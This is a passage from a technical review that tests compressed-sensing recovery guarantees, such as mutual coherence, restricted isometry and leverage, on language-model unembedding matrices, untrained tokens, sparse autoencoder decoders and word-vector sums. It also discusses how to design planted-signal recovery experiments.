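A direct test of whether real unembedding matrices are close to equiangular frames would compare the variance of their absolute cosines with 0, the value for a perfect equiangular frame, and about 0.36/d, the value for random directions. Computing μ separately for the most frequent tokens would also help, since the toy models suggest that rare tokens may be responsible for the largest cosines. Every vocabulary in these studies is far below the upper bound on the size of a real-valued equiangular frame, which is d(d + 1)/2 vectors, or about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096, so that bound would not explain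 a departure from equal angles.

### Nearest neighbours and what they allow

A token's cosine with its nearest neighbour gives a much better lower bound on μ than an average over all pairs. *LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this cosine in the embeddings of eight pretrained language models. Averaged over the vocabulary, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 across the models, even though more than 94 percent of token pairs in each model had an absolute cosine of at most 0.1.

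The largest cosine is at least the average of these per-token maxima. If the coherence is 0.23 or more, the guarantee covers at most k = 2, and if it is 0.49 or more, the guarantee covers only k = 1. The true limit is probably k = 1 in all eight models, since a single pair of spelling variants with a cosine of 1/3 or more rules out the guarantee for k = 2.

In a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, the 6 percent of pairs outside the nearly orthogonal share would still be about 500 million pairs. Among 130,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, only about one pair would have an absolute cosine above 0.1.

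Guha finds that many of the tokens with large cosines belong to clusters of spelling variants, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Some are hubs, each the nearest neighbour of ten or more other tokens. Tokens related only in meaning, such as "cat" and "dog", tend to be less similar. Guha speculates that each is more similar to a shared direction, such as one for animals, than to the other.

Hubs affect tests of larger groups of columns as well as μ. Suppose a hub has a cosine of 0.3 with each of ten variants. No pair would violate the condition for k = 2, but the Babel function μ₁(10) would be at least 3, far above 1. Applying the lower bound from the section on restricted isometry to the hub and six of its variants gives δ_7 ≥ √(6 × 0.09) ≈ 0.73, so the δ_2k guarantee would fail at k = 4.

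Tokens can also develop similar embeddings because similar text follows them. *Probability Signature* (2025) examines models trained on subsets of the Pile, a large text collection. In this data, tokens such as "/a", "/b" and "/c" most often precede an asterisk or a closing bracket, and their embeddings had high cosines with one another. The exception was "/e", which never occurred in the data. It is spelled like the others, so the similarity between embeddings seems to come from shared contexts rather than shared characters.

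Training pushes two columns of an unembedding matrix toward each other when their tokens can follow the same text. Liu and colleagues give the example of "cats" and "dogs", both of which can follow "I like". A final vector can more easily give both tokens a high score if their columns point in similar directions.

Overlap between word vectors can also help a network reconstruct its input when the words tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words present in Wikipedia passages, from a vocabulary of 10,000 words into at most 1,000 dimensions. "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so a positive inner product between their vectors moves the network's output for "Christmas" in the right direction. Related words formed clusters, and the months formed a circle.

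Prieto and colleagues show that some of the inner products between different columns carry information about which features are likely to be active, whereas the standard theorems treat them all as interference. A high μ may therefore partly reflect useful correlations between features. A decoder that uses these correlations might do well on ordinary text and still fail on the unusual combinations of features that a worst-case guarantee has to cover.

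Near-duplicates may matter less when the noise is random. Jia and colleagues added Gaussian noise to token vectors and checked whether the original token still had the highest cosine similarity with the noisy vector. With about 130,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, half of the tokens still ranked first when the noise was 14.2 times as long as the token vector. Their calculation for random directions gives 14.4.

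The noise can be this long because it spreads over 4,096 dimensions, so little of it lies along any one direction. By the paper's formula, noise at this level has a 0.07 percent chance of moving the vector closer to a given wrong token whose cosine with the true token is 0, and a 16 percent chance if the cosine is 0.9. An error pointing straight from one token towards another with cosine 0.9 needs a length of only 0.22 to make the two equally close. Other active tokens may not behave like random noise, so the result for one noisy token does not carry over directly to sums of several tokens.

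### Untrained tokens

A tokenizer usually gets its vocabulary from a separate dataset before the language model is trained, so some of its tokens occur rarely or never in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed ways to detect such tokens and found them in every model they tested, typically making up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary.

Whether these tokens raise μ depends on the matrix. In an unembedding matrix, every column receives an update at every training step, because training lowers the score of every token that was not the right answer. Tokens that are never the right answer receive similar updates, so they move away from the average output vector in a shared direction. This lets the model give all of them very low scores at once. The cosines between them can therefore be close to 1, even if the tokens are unrelated. Models that use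 the same matrix for embedding and unembedding have these near-duplicates in their embeddings too.

When the embedding matrix is separate from the unembedding matrix, the column of a token that never appears in the training data receives no update from the data. It stays at its random initial value unless weight decay, which repeatedly shrinks weights, moves it towards zero. Shrinking every coordinate by the same factor does not change the direction, so these columns should remain nearly orthogonal to one another. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) indirectly supports this. It describes each token as a weighted sum of its nearest neighbours and compares those weights between models. Most tokens had similar weights in different models, but some had no similarity at all, probably because their vectors were still at their random initial values.

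Very short columns make a restricted isometry test of the unscaled matrix fail immediately, and a column that has shrunk to exactly zero has no defined cosine. Scaling short columns to unit length fixes the first problem but gives noise left over from initialization the same weight as a trained token's column.

To confirm a candidate, Land and Bartolo prompted the model to repeat the token and checked whether its probability stayed below 1 percent. They set aside tokens that ordinary text can never produce and those that represent incomplete characters, then tested only the 2 percent of tokens that looked most suspicious.

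| Model | Tied | Vocabulary | Confirmed, out of those tested | Pairs among the confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | No | 32,000 | 20 of 639 | 190 |
| GPT-2 XL | Yes | 50,257 | 67 of 999 | 2,211 |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 128,256 | 556 of 2,540 | 154,290 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | No | 151,646 | 2,450 of 2,966 | about 3.0 million |
| Gemma 2B | Yes | 256,000 | 3,161 of 5,117 | about 5.0 million |

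A small group of tokens could create as many near-duplicates as it has pairs, although not every confirmed token is completely untrained. Models that reuse another model's tokenizer tend to have more confirmed tokens. GPT-J and Phi-2, which both use the GPT-2 tokenizer, have 200 and 103, compared with 67 in GPT-2 XL.

Researchers can identify most untrained tokens from the weights of an unembedding or tied matrix. Some vocabulary entries are certain to be unused, such as padding entries and the byte values F5 to FF, which never occur in valid UTF-8 text. Other tokens are probably untrained if their output vectors have a high cosine similarity to the average of these entries' vectors. For a separate embedding matrix, column length is a simpler indicator. In OLMo v1.7, checking only the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens found 175 untrained ones, while checking all 49,575 eligible tokens found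 191.

Removing spelling variants is harder to justify than removing untrained tokens. "Cat" and "cat" both occur in real text, so a measurement that excludes one of them describes a vocabulary the model does not use. A report could give μ for the full matrix, for the matrix without untrained tokens, and for the matrix with each cluster of spelling variants reduced to one token. The last figure would show how much of the coherence comes from variants, but it would not provide a guarantee for the model's full vocabulary.

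### Tokens that can never score highest

An unembedding matrix should allow each token to receive the highest score for at least one final vector h. Otherwise, the model can never rank that token first, whatever the earlier layers compute. This requirement is simpler than recovering several tokens from a sum.

David Demeter and colleagues showed in 2020 that, in a model without an offset on its scores, a token can never score strictly highest if its vector w_t lies in the convex hull of the other token vectors. This means that w_t is a weighted average of those vectors, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Its score w_tᵀh is then the same weighted average of their scores and can't exceed the largest of them, so some other token always scores at least as high. If w_t lies outside the hull, a plane separates it from all the other vectors, and the direction perpendicular to the plane,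 pointing toward w_t, is an h for which token t scores highest.

Whether a token can win depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. If all the columns have unit length and different directions, setting h = w_t gives token t a score of 1 and every other token less than 1, so every token can win. With unequal lengths, a short vector can lie inside the hull. For example, suppose the token vectors are the three colour directions and a fourth vector pointing halfway between red and green. The edge of the triangle is at distance 1/2 in that direction, so the fourth token can win if its vector is longer than 1/2 but not if it is shorter. Mutual coherence is the same in both cases because it ignores length.

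Centring the columns and applying normalisation weights can change the cosines a great deal, but neither affects this test. Subtracting the same vector from every column moves the whole hull without changing which points are inside it. Multiplying the matrix by an invertible map also leaves the same points inside, because it preserves weighted averages.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, built an exact test that also handles offsets. For each token they first try h = w_t. If another token i scores higher, they reflect h across the plane on which t and i have equal scores, and try again, up to 2,500 times. Most tokens pass quickly, because the first attempt succeeds whenever

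‖w_t‖ > ‖w_i‖ cos(w_t, w_i) for every other token i.

A near-duplicate with cosine similarity 0.9 can make this attempt fail only if its vector is at least 1.11 times as long as the token's. For any token still unresolved after 2,500 steps, a linear program either finds a suitable h or proves that none exists.

Grivas and colleagues tested seven language models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and found that every token could receive the highest score. Their search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of 143 translation models, 13 had tokens that could never receive the highest score, all from one collection of 32 models with a width of 512 and an offset on the scores. The 427 different tokens affected were mostly single characters or corrupted text, and only two were recognisable word stems. The researchers expect little effect on translation quality.

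The language models that Grivas and colleagues tested are now several years old and have smaller vocabularies than many current ones. However, a wide output layer is very unlikely to contain, by chance, tokens that can never be the top prediction. In a simulated output layer with 10,000 random token vectors, Grivas and colleagues expect no such tokens above about 30 dimensions. Demeter and colleagues had found such tokens in small language models, but the effect faded as the width approached 200.

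Training can still produce arrangements that are harder to check than random ones. Grivas and colleagues examined three Chinese-to-English models that differed only in random seed. They needed the linear program to check 3 tokens in one model, 8 in another and 366 in the third, although every token eventually passed. Infrequent tokens were generally the hardest to check.

A matrix can pass this test and still have very high coherence. Even one with thousands of near-duplicate pairs passes if the token vectors have suitable lengths, because each token needs only one h for which it scores highest, by any margin. Passing also does not show that the model ever produces that h, or that a sum of two token vectors can be decoded.

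## What has been measured in sparse autoencoder dictionaries

The features that later layers use may not be tokens, and the decoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the closest available estimate of their directions. Klindt and colleagues argue that sparse coding can recover a network's features when the conditions from compressed sensing hold. Researchers can check those conditions on an SAE's decoder matrix.

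### How the estimate depends on training

An SAE's decoder matrix differs from one training run to another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the atoms of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. The average cosine similarity between matched atoms was lower for wider SAEs and higher after longer training.

The researcher also chooses the number of atoms. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares two SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 atoms. Many atoms in the larger SAE closely match one in the smaller, but 657 do not. Coherence may therefore depend on the number of atoms.

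Wide SAEs often contain dead features, which never activate on ordinary data. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2 percent of features stayed inactive over ten million tokens at a width of 1 million, 35 percent at 4 million and 65 percent at 34 million. The largest SAE had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones.

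The share of dead features also depends on the activations. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the same recipe left almost no features dead on GPT-2 but 72 percent dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, more features were dead at initialization when some activation coordinates had a large mean relative to their variation. Such a mean can keep a feature's encoder output below zero on every input.

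A dead atom still has a direction, so it can determine μ even though no reconstruction uses it. Computing μ for live atoms only requires activation data as well as the decoder.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) drops atoms that activate on fewer than one input in a million before counting duplicates. It groups the remaining atoms so that every pair in a group has a cosine above a threshold, then averages the duplicate count over thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. This standard is looser than coherence requires, because a dictionary with no duplicates by this count could still have two atoms with a cosine of 0.59, and the coherence guarantee would then hold only for k = 1.

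### Near-duplicate and opposite atoms

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) provides direct evidence about μ. Using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, they computed the cosine between each atom and its nearest neighbour at layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter model. These cosines were well above those of random directions. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 atoms had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, so μ is above 0.97 and coherence guarantees only k = 1. Some of these atoms were live, but they were not typical of the rest.

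The researchers were looking for groups of atoms that together cover one continuously varying feature. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, and an SAE covers the circle with evenly spaced atoms. Neighbouring atoms have a cosine of 0.87 if there are 12 of them and 0.998 if there are 100. Here μ depends on how finely the SAE divides one feature, and a high value doesn't mean two separate features interfere with each other in the model.

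Opposite atoms also raise μ. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes pairs of atoms with nearly opposite encoder directions and nearly opposite decoder directions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello explain in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that most SAEs allow only nonnegative strengths, so they need two atoms to represent a quantity that can take either sign. As in the earlier example of two features in one dimension, a ReLU readout can still separate these atoms if only one is active at a time. The largest positive cosine and the most negative one are therefore worth reporting separately.

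### Leverage and the mean-square floor

Borobia and colleagues measured average overlap in 40 released matrices, allowing each feature the best possible linear probe. For feature i, let v be a probe with vᵀw_i = 1, and let its cross-talk be the sum of its squared responses to the other n − 1 columns. The smallest possible cross-talk follows in three steps:

1. The squared responses to all n columns add up to vᵀ(WWᵀ)v. The response to w_i contributes 1, so the cross-talk is vᵀ(WWᵀ)v − 1.
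2. The leverage of feature i is ℓ_i = w_iᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹w_i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, 1 = (vᵀw_i)² ≤ ℓ_i · vᵀ(WWᵀ)v, so the cross-talk is at least 1/ℓ_i − 1. The probe (WWᵀ)⁻¹w_i/ℓ_i attains this minimum.
3. The leverages add up to the trace of (WWᵀ)⁻¹WWᵀ, which is d. With a fixed total, the sum of the values 1/ℓ_i is smallest when every leverage equals d/n. The cross-talk per pair of features is then (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), the square of the Welch bound.

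This last value is the mean-square floor. Let R be the smallest average cross-talk that a given matrix allows, divided by the floor, and let r_i = ℓ_i·n/d be each leverage relative to the average. Then

R = 1 + (n / (n − d)) · (average of (r_i − 1)²/r_i).

The amount by which R exceeds 1 therefore measures how unevenly leverage is spread across the features, and very low values count the most. An atom has low leverage when it lies in directions that many other atoms share. The three colour directions all have leverage 2/3, so R = 1. The columns (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have leverages 1/2, 1/2 and 1, so R = 4/3.

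### Forty matrices and their controls

The paper's abstract describes the 40 matrices as 24 SAE decoders and 16 MLP down-projections (the MLPs' output matrices), although the text sometimes calls them all SAEs. The matrices have 576 to 4,096 dimensions and between 4.5 and 85.3 columns per dimension. Borobia and colleagues scaled all columns to unit length and compared each matrix with a random Gaussian matrix of the same shape. The 40 matrices have seven shapes, so there are seven random matrices as controls.

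All 40 matrices had a higher R than their controls. R ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018 for the matrices and from 1.0000 to 1.0005 for the controls. The table gives the results for the SAEs.

| SAEs | Number | R | R of the random matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen models | 11 | 1.0055 to 1.2018 | 1.0000 to 1.0001 |
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 1.0674 to 1.0749 | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 10 | 1.0105 to 1.1351 | 1.0001 |
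| Randomly initialised SmolLM2-135M | 10 | 1.0038 to 1.0065 | 1.0001 |

A value of R near 1 is not evidence of learned structure, because random matrices achieve it too. The difference from random matrices is also modest. Even at R = 1.2018, the root-mean-square interference with the best probes is only about 10 percent above the floor.

The last row of the table comes from a test of whether fitting an SAE alone makes leverage uneven. The research group EleutherAI had trained SAEs with the same recipe and data on SmolLM2 and on a randomly initialised copy of it. R was lower for the random copy in all ten paired layers, and Borobia and colleagues conclude that the excess reflects what the model learned. The support for this conclusion varies by layer, since the random copy's excess was about 5 percent of the trained model's at layer 18 but over 40 percent at layer 3. The comparison also covers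 only one model.

R varied more with the layer than with the width of the SAE. In Qwen3-8B, R was 1.08 at layer 4, 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at layer 30. In Pythia-160M, R stayed near 1.07 as the number of atoms per dimension rose from 5.3 to 85.3.

Low leverage also limits affine probes, as shown earlier. For each matrix, Borobia and colleagues found the smallest k at which their leverage bound proves that an affine probe fails for at least one feature. This k ranged from 13 to 45 across the 40 matrices and was 4 to 40 lower than in the controls.

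They describe a random matrix as "still safe" at sparsities where a released one already fails, but the bound does not establish this because it shows only where failure is certain, and failure can begin with far fewer active features. In one of their small networks, leverage predicts failure at 11 active features, while the exact test puts the limit at 4. The comparison of 4 to 40 is therefore between the points at which failure becomes provable.

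Dead features complicate both measurements. A dead atom changes the leverage of every other atom without affecting anything the SAE computes, so two SAEs that behave identically can have different values of R. Borobia and colleagues used only the decoders and could not remove dead atoms.

### Equal averages, different guarantees

Borobia and colleagues give an example of a matrix that meets the mean-square floor exactly but is useless for recovery. It consists of several copies of one orthonormal basis placed side by side. With eight copies in 4,096 dimensions, WWᵀ is 8 times the identity, every leverage is 1/8, and R is exactly 1. But eight features share each basis direction, so no decoder can determine which of them is active, even when all other features are off.

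The eight orthonormal bases from the section on mutual coherence form a matrix with the same shape as the eight copies, the same R of 1, and the same mean squared cosine between columns, 7/32,767. However, μ is 1/64 for the eight different bases, which guarantees recovery up to k = 32, and 1 for the eight copies, from which even a single active feature cannot be recovered.

Average overlap is therefore not a substitute for the mutual coherence μ. For the Qwen3-8B SAE, R = 1.2018 raises the lower bound on μ only from 0.0151 to 0.0166. R can also fail to reveal a vector that all the atoms share. Giving every atom of a random dictionary the same large extra coordinate brings all the cosines close to 1 but hardly changes the leverages.

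*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses μ for the mean squared cosine between atoms rather than for mutual coherence, so substituting its values into the coherence theorem would give a false guarantee.

### The Babel function in SAEs

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, computed the Babel function for five kinds of SAE trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Each SAE had 1,000 atoms, with a target of 10 active per image. Four of the SAEs choose all their active atoms in one step. The fifth, MP-SAE, uses matching pursuit. Like orthogonal matching pursuit, this method picks atoms one at a time, but it does not refit the strengths of the atoms already picked.

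A one-step encoder has trouble separating similar atoms. Suppose two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and only the first is active, with strength 1. The activation's inner products with the two atoms are 1 and 0.9, so an encoder that uses the decoder directions as its weights will probably select both. Matching pursuit selects the first atom and subtracts its contribution, which leaves a residual of zero, so it doesn't select the second.

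The Babel function was higher for MP-SAE's full dictionary than for the other four, but lower for the atoms MP-SAE selected for each image. Among the one-step designs, ReLU had the most overlap and TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest outputs, had the least, both in full dictionaries and in selected atoms. A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), found the same contrast between MP-SAE and standard SAEs on four vision models, using 25 atoms per dimension.

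Low overlap among the selected atoms means that their strengths are well determined once the support is fixed, but the encoder may still have selected the wrong atoms. Tropp's recovery condition also limits the overlap between active and inactive atoms, and a dictionary with a high Babel function contains at least one atom with a large total overlap with others. Matching pursuit tends by design to avoid selecting similar atoms, so the low overlap is partly a result of the algorithm.

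### Guaranteed sparsity and active features

SAEs usually activate more features per token than coherence-based recovery guarantees could cover, even if the atoms were arranged to minimize coherence. The table shows this for four dictionary shapes from the study by Borobia and colleagues. The last column applies the typical-case threshold that Donoho and Tanner computed for basis pursuit with large random matrices.

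| SAE | Active features | Largest k guaranteed at the Welch bound | Largest k guaranteed for random directions | Typical limit of basis pursuit for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, d = 4,096, n = 65,536 | 50 | 33 | 5 | about 670 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, d = 2,048, n = 32,768 | 50 | 23 | 4 | about 340 |
| Pythia-160M, d = 768, n = 65,536 | 64 | 14 | 2 | about 85 |
| SmolLM2-135M, d = 576, n = 36,864 | 64 | 12 | 2 | about 67 |

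Leverage proves that by k = 45 active features at the latest, each of the 24 SAEs has at least one feature that no affine probe can detect in every combination. The SAEs use 50 or 64 active features, so this failure occurs at their normal sparsities.

These are worst-case limits, and ordinary text may never produce the combinations that cause failure. The last column supports this, since basis pursuit would usually succeed at all four sparsities if directions and supports were random, although only by a small margin for SmolLM2.

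A simple threshold readout has a smaller margin for error. Suppose the active features have equal strength and the threshold is half that strength. The Gaussian estimate used earlier for random directions then gives about one wrong reading in every five inputs for a matrix of the Qwen3-8B shape, and about 2,500 per input for the SmolLM2 shape. A TopK encoder limits the number of features it reports, but some of those features can still be wrong.

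Features that are active together may also overlap more than random directions do. Nelson and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 4,096 atoms, 40 active per input, on 768-dimensional activations from Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, a vision model. For each input, they took the 80 atoms with the largest encoder outputs, computed the eigenvalues of their Gram matrix, and averaged the squared differences from 1. Standard TopK SAEs averaged 0.183 on Pythia and 0.163 on DINOv2. This measure equals 79 times the mean squared cosine between pairs of the 80 atoms, so random directions would give about 79/768, or 0.103.

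Nelson and colleagues call their condition approximate restricted isometry because it covers only the combined supports of pairs of observed inputs. They prove that two SAEs trained on the same data must learn nearly the same atoms and assign them nearly the same strengths if the condition holds, reconstruction error is small, and the features occur in varied enough combinations.

The restricted isometry condition depends on the largest deviation of any eigenvalue from 1, but the reported measurement is an average. A result of 0.183 implies that δ is at least √0.183 ≈ 0.43 for some group of atoms, but sets no useful upper limit. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the extreme eigenvalues are already about 0.46 and 1.75.

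Comparing training runs gives a more direct test of stability. For two TopK SAEs trained on the same Pythia activations, matched atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. Their sets of active atoms overlapped about as much as two sets of 40 with 23 members in common. When Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, the overlap fell to the equivalent of about 21 common members. Differences between the dictionaries and decoding errors could both contribute to the incomplete overlap, and this comparison does not separate them. Nelson and colleagues also caution that stability on the training distribution may not carry over to other inputs.

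## Testing recovery directly with known sparse signals

To test recovery against a known answer, the experimenter picks a sparse vector x (the planted signal), computes h = Wx, runs a decoder on h and compares the output with x. When two SAEs disagree about which features are active, there is no known answer to compare them with. The planted-signal test works for any matrix, including one that fails every certificate or is too large to certify.

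If basis pursuit returns anything other than x for even one k-sparse x, then W lacks the null space property at sparsity k, and δ_2k is at least 0.707 however W is scaled. Successes only bound the failure rate on the distribution from which the test vectors were drawn. If 200 out of 200 trials succeed, we can be 95 percent confident that this rate is below about 1.5 percent.

### Designing the test

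Random supports match the assumption of most typical-case theorems, but features that occur together in real data may be easier or harder to separate than random ones. For an embedding matrix, setting x to the token counts of a passage of text gives a natural support. Prieto and colleagues vary k by merging a chosen number of consecutive text records into one list of the words present, so larger blocks give longer lists with realistic co-occurrence. For an SAE decoder, the natural supports are the sets of features that the SAE's encoder activates on real inputs, so they may leave out combinations that the encoder misses.

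When h is exact, whether basis pursuit recovers x depends only on the support of x and the signs of its entries. One trial therefore gives the result for every vector with the same support and signs, and nonnegative signals need only one trial per support, with every nonzero entry set to 1. The sizes of the entries do affect orthogonal matching pursuit, which takes the best match first, and thresholded readout, which can miss weak features. Tests of those two decoders should use realistic sizes, such as token counts or recorded SAE activations.

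Without noise in h, the test measures only the geometry of W. Real activations also contain parts that the sparse model doesn't capture, which made up as much as 35 percent of the variance for the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues. Adding a real SAE's reconstruction errors to h is more realistic than adding Gaussian noise of the same size, because the errors may align with other atoms.

The result of a recovery test depends on the decoder, so experimenters should state which one they used. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* likewise defines a matrix's packing degree, the number of recoverable features per dimension, relative to a stated decoder.

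**Controls.** Running the same test on a random matrix of the same shape, with the same supports, gives a baseline for recovery without training. The range of k should extend to the point where recovery fails on the random matrix. For a matrix of the Qwen3-8B dictionary's shape, basis pursuit should usually recover up to about 670 active features from random directions. If recovery succeeds on both matrices at k = 50, then 50 is probably safe, but the result doesn't show whether training helped. A second control keeps the trained matrix and shuffles which column belongs to which token. Shuffling preserves every cosine, so any change in the success rate comes from where training placed the tokens that occur together.

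The strictest score is the share of trials in which the decoder finds exactly the right support. The F1 score gives partial credit by combining precision, the share of returned words that are correct, with recall, the share of true words that are returned. If a decoder returns 22 words for a 20-word document and 18 are correct, F1 is 2 × 18 / (20 + 22), or about 0.86.

Basis pursuit rarely gets close to the right answer without reaching it. If W has the largest possible spark, d + 1, any two different solutions must together use at least d + 1 columns. With d = 200 and 20 true words, a wrong solution has at least 181 nonzero entries, so the solver's F1 falls below 0.2 unless the scorer ignores small entries. An experimenter can also recognise success without looking at x, because at most one exact solution can have d/2 or fewer nonzero entries.

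### Word vectors and real documents

The main experiment of this kind used word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe, older counterparts to a transformer's token embeddings that place words from similar contexts close together. In *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018) used documents from two sentiment classification datasets, SST and IMDB, with IMDB documents on average more than ten times as long as those in SST. They summed the vectors of all the words in a document, ran basis pursuit on the sum, and computed the F1 score of the retrieved words.

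The word vectors had between 50 and 1,600 dimensions and were trained on Amazon reviews with a method similar to GloVe. The control vectors had random signs as entries and were scaled to unit length. When results were averaged over 200 documents from each collection, near-perfect recovery required about half as many dimensions with the trained vectors as with the random ones.

The standard guarantees cannot explain this result. Arora and colleagues argue that trained word vectors violate both incoherence and restricted isometry by design, because synonyms have large inner products. They inferred this from the training objective rather than measuring μ or δ_k, but one pair of synonyms with a cosine above 0.707 is enough to rule out the δ_2k guarantee. Typical-case theorems that require most supports to consist of nearly orthogonal columns don't apply either, because training pushes together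 the vectors of words that appear in the same text.

At 200 dimensions, the trained vectors beat random vectors on real documents but did worse on words picked at random. If the random words were drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, they differed from real documents in frequency as well as co-occurrence, because real documents consist mostly of frequent words. Drawing words in proportion to their frequency would show how much of the effect is due to co-occurrence.

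The size of the advantage also depended on the embedding. Arora and colleagues tested several widely used word vectors at 300 dimensions, all restricted to the same vocabulary. When scaled to unit length, these vectors matched random vectors on SST and beat them on IMDB. The vectors from the main experiment did best and were the only ones that performed well without scaling. Sensitivity to length is expected because basis pursuit favours long columns.

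Orthogonal matching pursuit often failed where basis pursuit succeeded. A variant that discards negative coefficients at each step recovered documents from the main experiment's vectors almost as often as basis pursuit did, but it performed poorly with GloVe, even though the two embeddings have similar training objectives.

Arora and colleagues prove that if W nearly preserves the distances between documents' word counts, a linear classifier on the sums of word vectors does nearly as well as the best one on the counts. Random vectors meet this condition, which is a form of restricted isometry. Successfully recovering words from sums of trained vectors does not show that trained vectors meet it too, so it does not establish that the theorem applies to them. Trained vectors still worked well in practice. On IMDB, a linear classifier reached 89.2 percent accuracy with sums of 1,600-dimensional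 GloVe vectors and 88.3 percent with the full word counts.

### Active columns as a face of a polytope

Word counts are never negative, so the decoder can minimise the sum of the entries of z subject to Wz = h and z ≥ 0. Khodak's master's thesis, *On the Compressed Sensing Properties of Word Embeddings* (2018), which extends the work with Arora, uses a theorem by Donoho and Tanner to describe when this succeeds. The decoder recovers every nonnegative x with support S if and only if the columns of W indexed by S are the corners of a face of the convex hull of the origin and all the columns of W.

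Khodak restates the condition as the supporting hyperplane property. A matrix has this property for S if its columns are in general position and some hyperplane contains all the columns in S, with the origin and every other column strictly on one side. In symbols, there must be a vector a and a number b > 0 with

aᵀw_i = b for every i in S, and aᵀw_j < b for every other j.

To see why this is enough, let z be any nonnegative solution of Wz = Wx. Taking the inner product of both sides with a makes the right side b times the sum of x's entries. The left side becomes Σ z_j aᵀw_j, which is at most b times the sum of z's entries, and strictly less if z uses any column outside S. So every solution that uses a column outside S has a larger sum than x. The columns in S are independent, so x is the only solution supported on S.

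For the red and green directions, a = (1, √3) and b = 1 satisfy both conditions, since aᵀw is 1 for both and −2 for blue. The decoder therefore recovers every mixture of red and green, including yellow. It does not recover salmon, which mixes all three colours, because no line passes through all three.

A slightly larger example suggests why trained vectors can allow better recovery than random ones. Suppose the columns are twelve unit vectors in the plane, pointing at the hours on a clock face. The polytope is a regular 12-sided polygon whose edges join neighbouring hours, so the decoder recovers the pair 12 and 1, whose cosine is 0.87, but not the pair 12 and 2. The vectors for 12 and 2 add up to a vector of length 1.73 pointing at 1, so the decoder returns hour 1 with strength 1.73, which is less than the correct total of 2.

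Only 12 of the 66 possible pairs are recoverable, so the decoder succeeds on about 18 percent of random pairs. If real documents contained only neighbouring hours, it would succeed on all of them. Twelve random directions around the circle would almost always have 12 recoverable pairs too, but these would be unrelated to the pairs that occur in documents.

Greedy decoding fails here even when the two vectors in the sum are neighbours. When h is the sum of vectors 12 and 1, orthogonal matching pursuit first picks one of the two, say 12, and subtracts the best fit. The remainder is perpendicular to 12, so it points exactly in the direction of 3. The algorithm then picks 3, fits h perfectly with 12 and 3, and stops with the wrong pair.

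Checking the property for one support is a linear program. The unknowns are a and b, with one equation for each active column and one inequality for the origin and for each inactive column. Multiplying a and b by the same positive number does not affect whether these constraints hold, so the strict inequalities can be written as aᵀw_j ≤ b − 1. Khodak found such programs hard to solve in practice and instead minimised a smooth penalty on violated inequalities, which reaches zero exactly when the property holds. The result covers all positive strengths on that support but no other support, so certifying every set of k columns would require too many checks to be feasible.

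Khodak ran the check on samples of 500 documents from SST and IMDB and found that trained vectors satisfied the property more often than random ones. The thesis plots the shares but does not give percentages. Khodak's informal explanation is that words from one document lie close together, so a hyperplane can more easily separate them from the rest of the vocabulary.

Khodak found that the words nearest to a document's sum are not always the words in the document. Basis pursuit recovers some of the document's words even though their inner product with the sum is small or negative. A readout that uses each word's own column would rank these words below many that aren't in the document. Khodak leaves a rigorous explanation to future work.

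### Sets of similar words

In *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors*, Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li (2018) tested sets of words chosen by their position in the vector space instead of by their appearance in a text. They averaged the vectors of the words in a set and tried to recover both the words and their weights.

The number of words that could be recovered depended heavily on the decoder. With 100,000 words in 300 dimensions, taking the nearest neighbours of their average vector recovered sets of 2 words. LASSO, which minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights, recovered sets of 5 at a fixed λ. A third method varied λ from 0 to 1, kept a shortlist of the 300 words with the highest weights, and solved exactly for the weights of those words. It recovered sets of 36. The shortlist only has to contain all the correct words, because 300 linearly independent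 vectors in 300 dimensions determine the weights.

For random sets, the results roughly matched the thresholds that Donoho and Tanner derived for random matrices. Summers-Stay and colleagues give these thresholds for 10,000 words:

| Dimensions | Words recoverable in most sets | Words recoverable in every set |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 3 |
| 300 | 41 | 11 |
| 600 | 97 | 25 |

The researchers justify using the theory by noting that the word vectors look normally distributed. That makes the middle column plausible for random sets. But a good fit to most of the vectors cannot support the last column, which is a guarantee for every set, including the few with unusual geometry.

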